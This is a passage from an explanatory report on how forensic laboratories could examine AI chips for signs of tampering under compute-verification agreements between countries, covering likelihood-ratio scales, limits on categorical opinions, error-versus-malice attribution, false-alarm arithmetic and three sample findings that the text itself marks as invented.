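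The inspectorate's own laboratory would have the opposite bias, since its employer is looking for violations. According to *Forensic Evidence*, the US National Research Council called in a 2009 report for forensic science to be removed from the control of law enforcement. For AI chips, the manufacturer could supply design data and make specialised measurements on coded samples, while an independent laboratory interprets the results. The manufacturer could still give the laboratory the wrong layout, so the laboratory should check part of it against a reference unit.

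### Verbal scales and claims of certainty

Many reports express the likelihood ratio as a phrase instead of a number. The two scales below divide the ratio at nearly the same points but use different words.

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI | Forensic Science Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Weak support (from 2) | Slightly more probable (from 3) |
| 10 to 100 | Moderate support | More probable |
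| 100 to 1,000 | Moderately strong support | Much more probable |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | Strong support | Very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1,000,000 | Very strong support | No term |
| Above 1,000,000 | Extremely strong support | No term |

The trace with a ratio of 90 gives "moderate support" for alteration, yet the chip in the example was 92 percent likely to be unaltered. The report should therefore say that the phrase describes the finding, not the probability that someone altered the chip. It should also show the whole scale, since "moderate" means little without the terms on either side.

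Examiners can also choose too strong a phrase. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners reported "strong support" that two photographs showed the same person, although the calculated ratio for that pair was about 27. The same could easily happen with chips, for which there is less data. The Regulator considers a ratio above 1,000 for a single observation unlikely without a relevant, high-quality data set. An examiner who relies on experience alone should say so and not convert the chosen phrase back into a number.

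The international standard for forensic interpretation, ISO 21043-4 (*Forensic sciences*, part 4, 2025), requires laboratories to document their methods and to justify and record any departure from them. It makes likelihood ratios central but also permits categorical opinions if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative explanation. In *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026) object that this again allows experts to claim certainty. An examiner can rule out the alternatives that came to mind, but a claim of impossibility also rules out those nobody considered. They add that such a claim moves the decision from the court to the expert.

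Their objection applies strongly to chips. An examiner who says gallium can reach a die only through an ion beam may not have thought of liquid-metal thermal compound. Categorical exclusions are easier to defend. If a die's layout differs from that of the registered model, the laboratory can reasonably say that it is not the registered die. The Regulator generally limits categorical opinions to questions of source like this one.

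### Does verification need an answer of "error" or "malice"?

In an arms-control setting, an inconclusive finding could be a political problem. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a way for rival countries to check each other's AI work by recording the network traffic of their servers. Eventually some record will not match, which could be due to cheating, a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, or checking software that misjudged an unusual case. The threat of discovery deters a country less if it can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, but if its rival treats every malfunction as cheating, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement.

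Cankaya concludes that the parties must agree beforehand on steps of increasing disclosure and investigation that end "in attribution to either technical error, or malice". Cankaya does not describe such a procedure in the draft, but asks readers how to design one and what lessons to draw from the verification of chemical, biological and nuclear agreements.

Laboratory examination could be one of the last steps when the suspected cause is a damaged chip. It can sometimes establish a technical error, for instance when a void is in the expected place and the operating record explains it. It can also find a foreign contact that no malfunction would produce. But it cannot guarantee an answer, because a burn may have destroyed the evidence and some attacks leave none. Some cases also fit neither "error" nor "malice", such as when a workshop damaged the chip through carelessness or a previous owner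 altered it before the country under inspection bought it.

Deterrence may not require a finding on every chip. Cankaya borrows a model in which a cheat who wants to stay hidden gives up once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. If a laboratory recognised 30 percent of altered chips and examined ten altered chips, the chance of recognising at least one would be 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent, assuming the ten results are independent. If the cheat altered all ten chips by the same method and it left no marks, the chance could be close to zero.

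False accusations accumulate in the same way. A laboratory that examined 5,000 unaltered chips a year with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would wrongly report 50. Re-examining those 50 with a second, independent test that had a false-alarm rate of 0.5 percent would cut this to about one every four years. The parties would therefore need a confirming test before any accusation, even though that test would also miss some real alterations.

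Some cases would remain unresolved, and the parties could agree on the consequences of these instead of forcing them into one category. Suppose 5,000 chips are returned each year and 2 percent of them, or 100, normally stay unexplained. If these cases are independent, more than 130 would occur by chance in a year only about once in 600 years. The agreement could allow extra inspections if the count exceeded 130, without accusing anyone. Like Shavit's rule for lost chips, this rule would miss a few altered chips hidden among the normal 100.

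### Three model findings

*Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises reports that use "inconclusive" to mean the examiner reached no conclusion. Each finding below therefore names the explanations compared and gives the reason for the result. A full report would also include the verbal scale, the data behind each probability, and a statement that new information could change the opinion. The facts and the detection rate in these findings are invented.

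**Supported**

> The laboratory compared two explanations: that someone made an electrical contact with a wire beside the key storage after the chip left the factory, and that a workshop only replaced the lid. It found two holes filled with tungsten, carbon and gallium, and a scratched pad above one of them. The factory map shows neither hole. In the laboratory's opinion, these findings are much more probable if someone made the contact than if a workshop only replaced the lid, and they support alteration after manufacture. The laboratory based this opinion on experience, eight reference units and two control cuts, and assumed that the factory map is genuine. It cannot say who made the contact, why, or whether anyone read a key.

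**Inconclusive**

> The laboratory compared two possible causes, an accidental surge and deliberate overvoltage. It found electrically induced physical damage (EIPD) across the key storage and half of the surrounding security circuits. Both causes produced similar damage in reference units, so the findings do not favour either one. The burn also destroyed areas where a cut or an added connection might have been. The laboratory can neither support nor exclude deliberate damage. The voltage regulator's fault record, which the owner has not supplied, might show whether the board delivered a surge.

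**Not supported**

The laboratory considered whether someone had altered the security circuits or a workshop had only repaired the cooling. Either could explain the replaced lid, new thermal paste and cracked die. The laboratory mapped the entire back of the die in infrared and imaged the security circuits with an electron microscope, and found no pit, hole, cut wire or foreign metal in those areas. These findings are more probable after a repair alone than after an alteration of the circuits. In blind tests, this search found 60 percent of alterations. It cannot detect optical probing that leaves the silicon unchanged.
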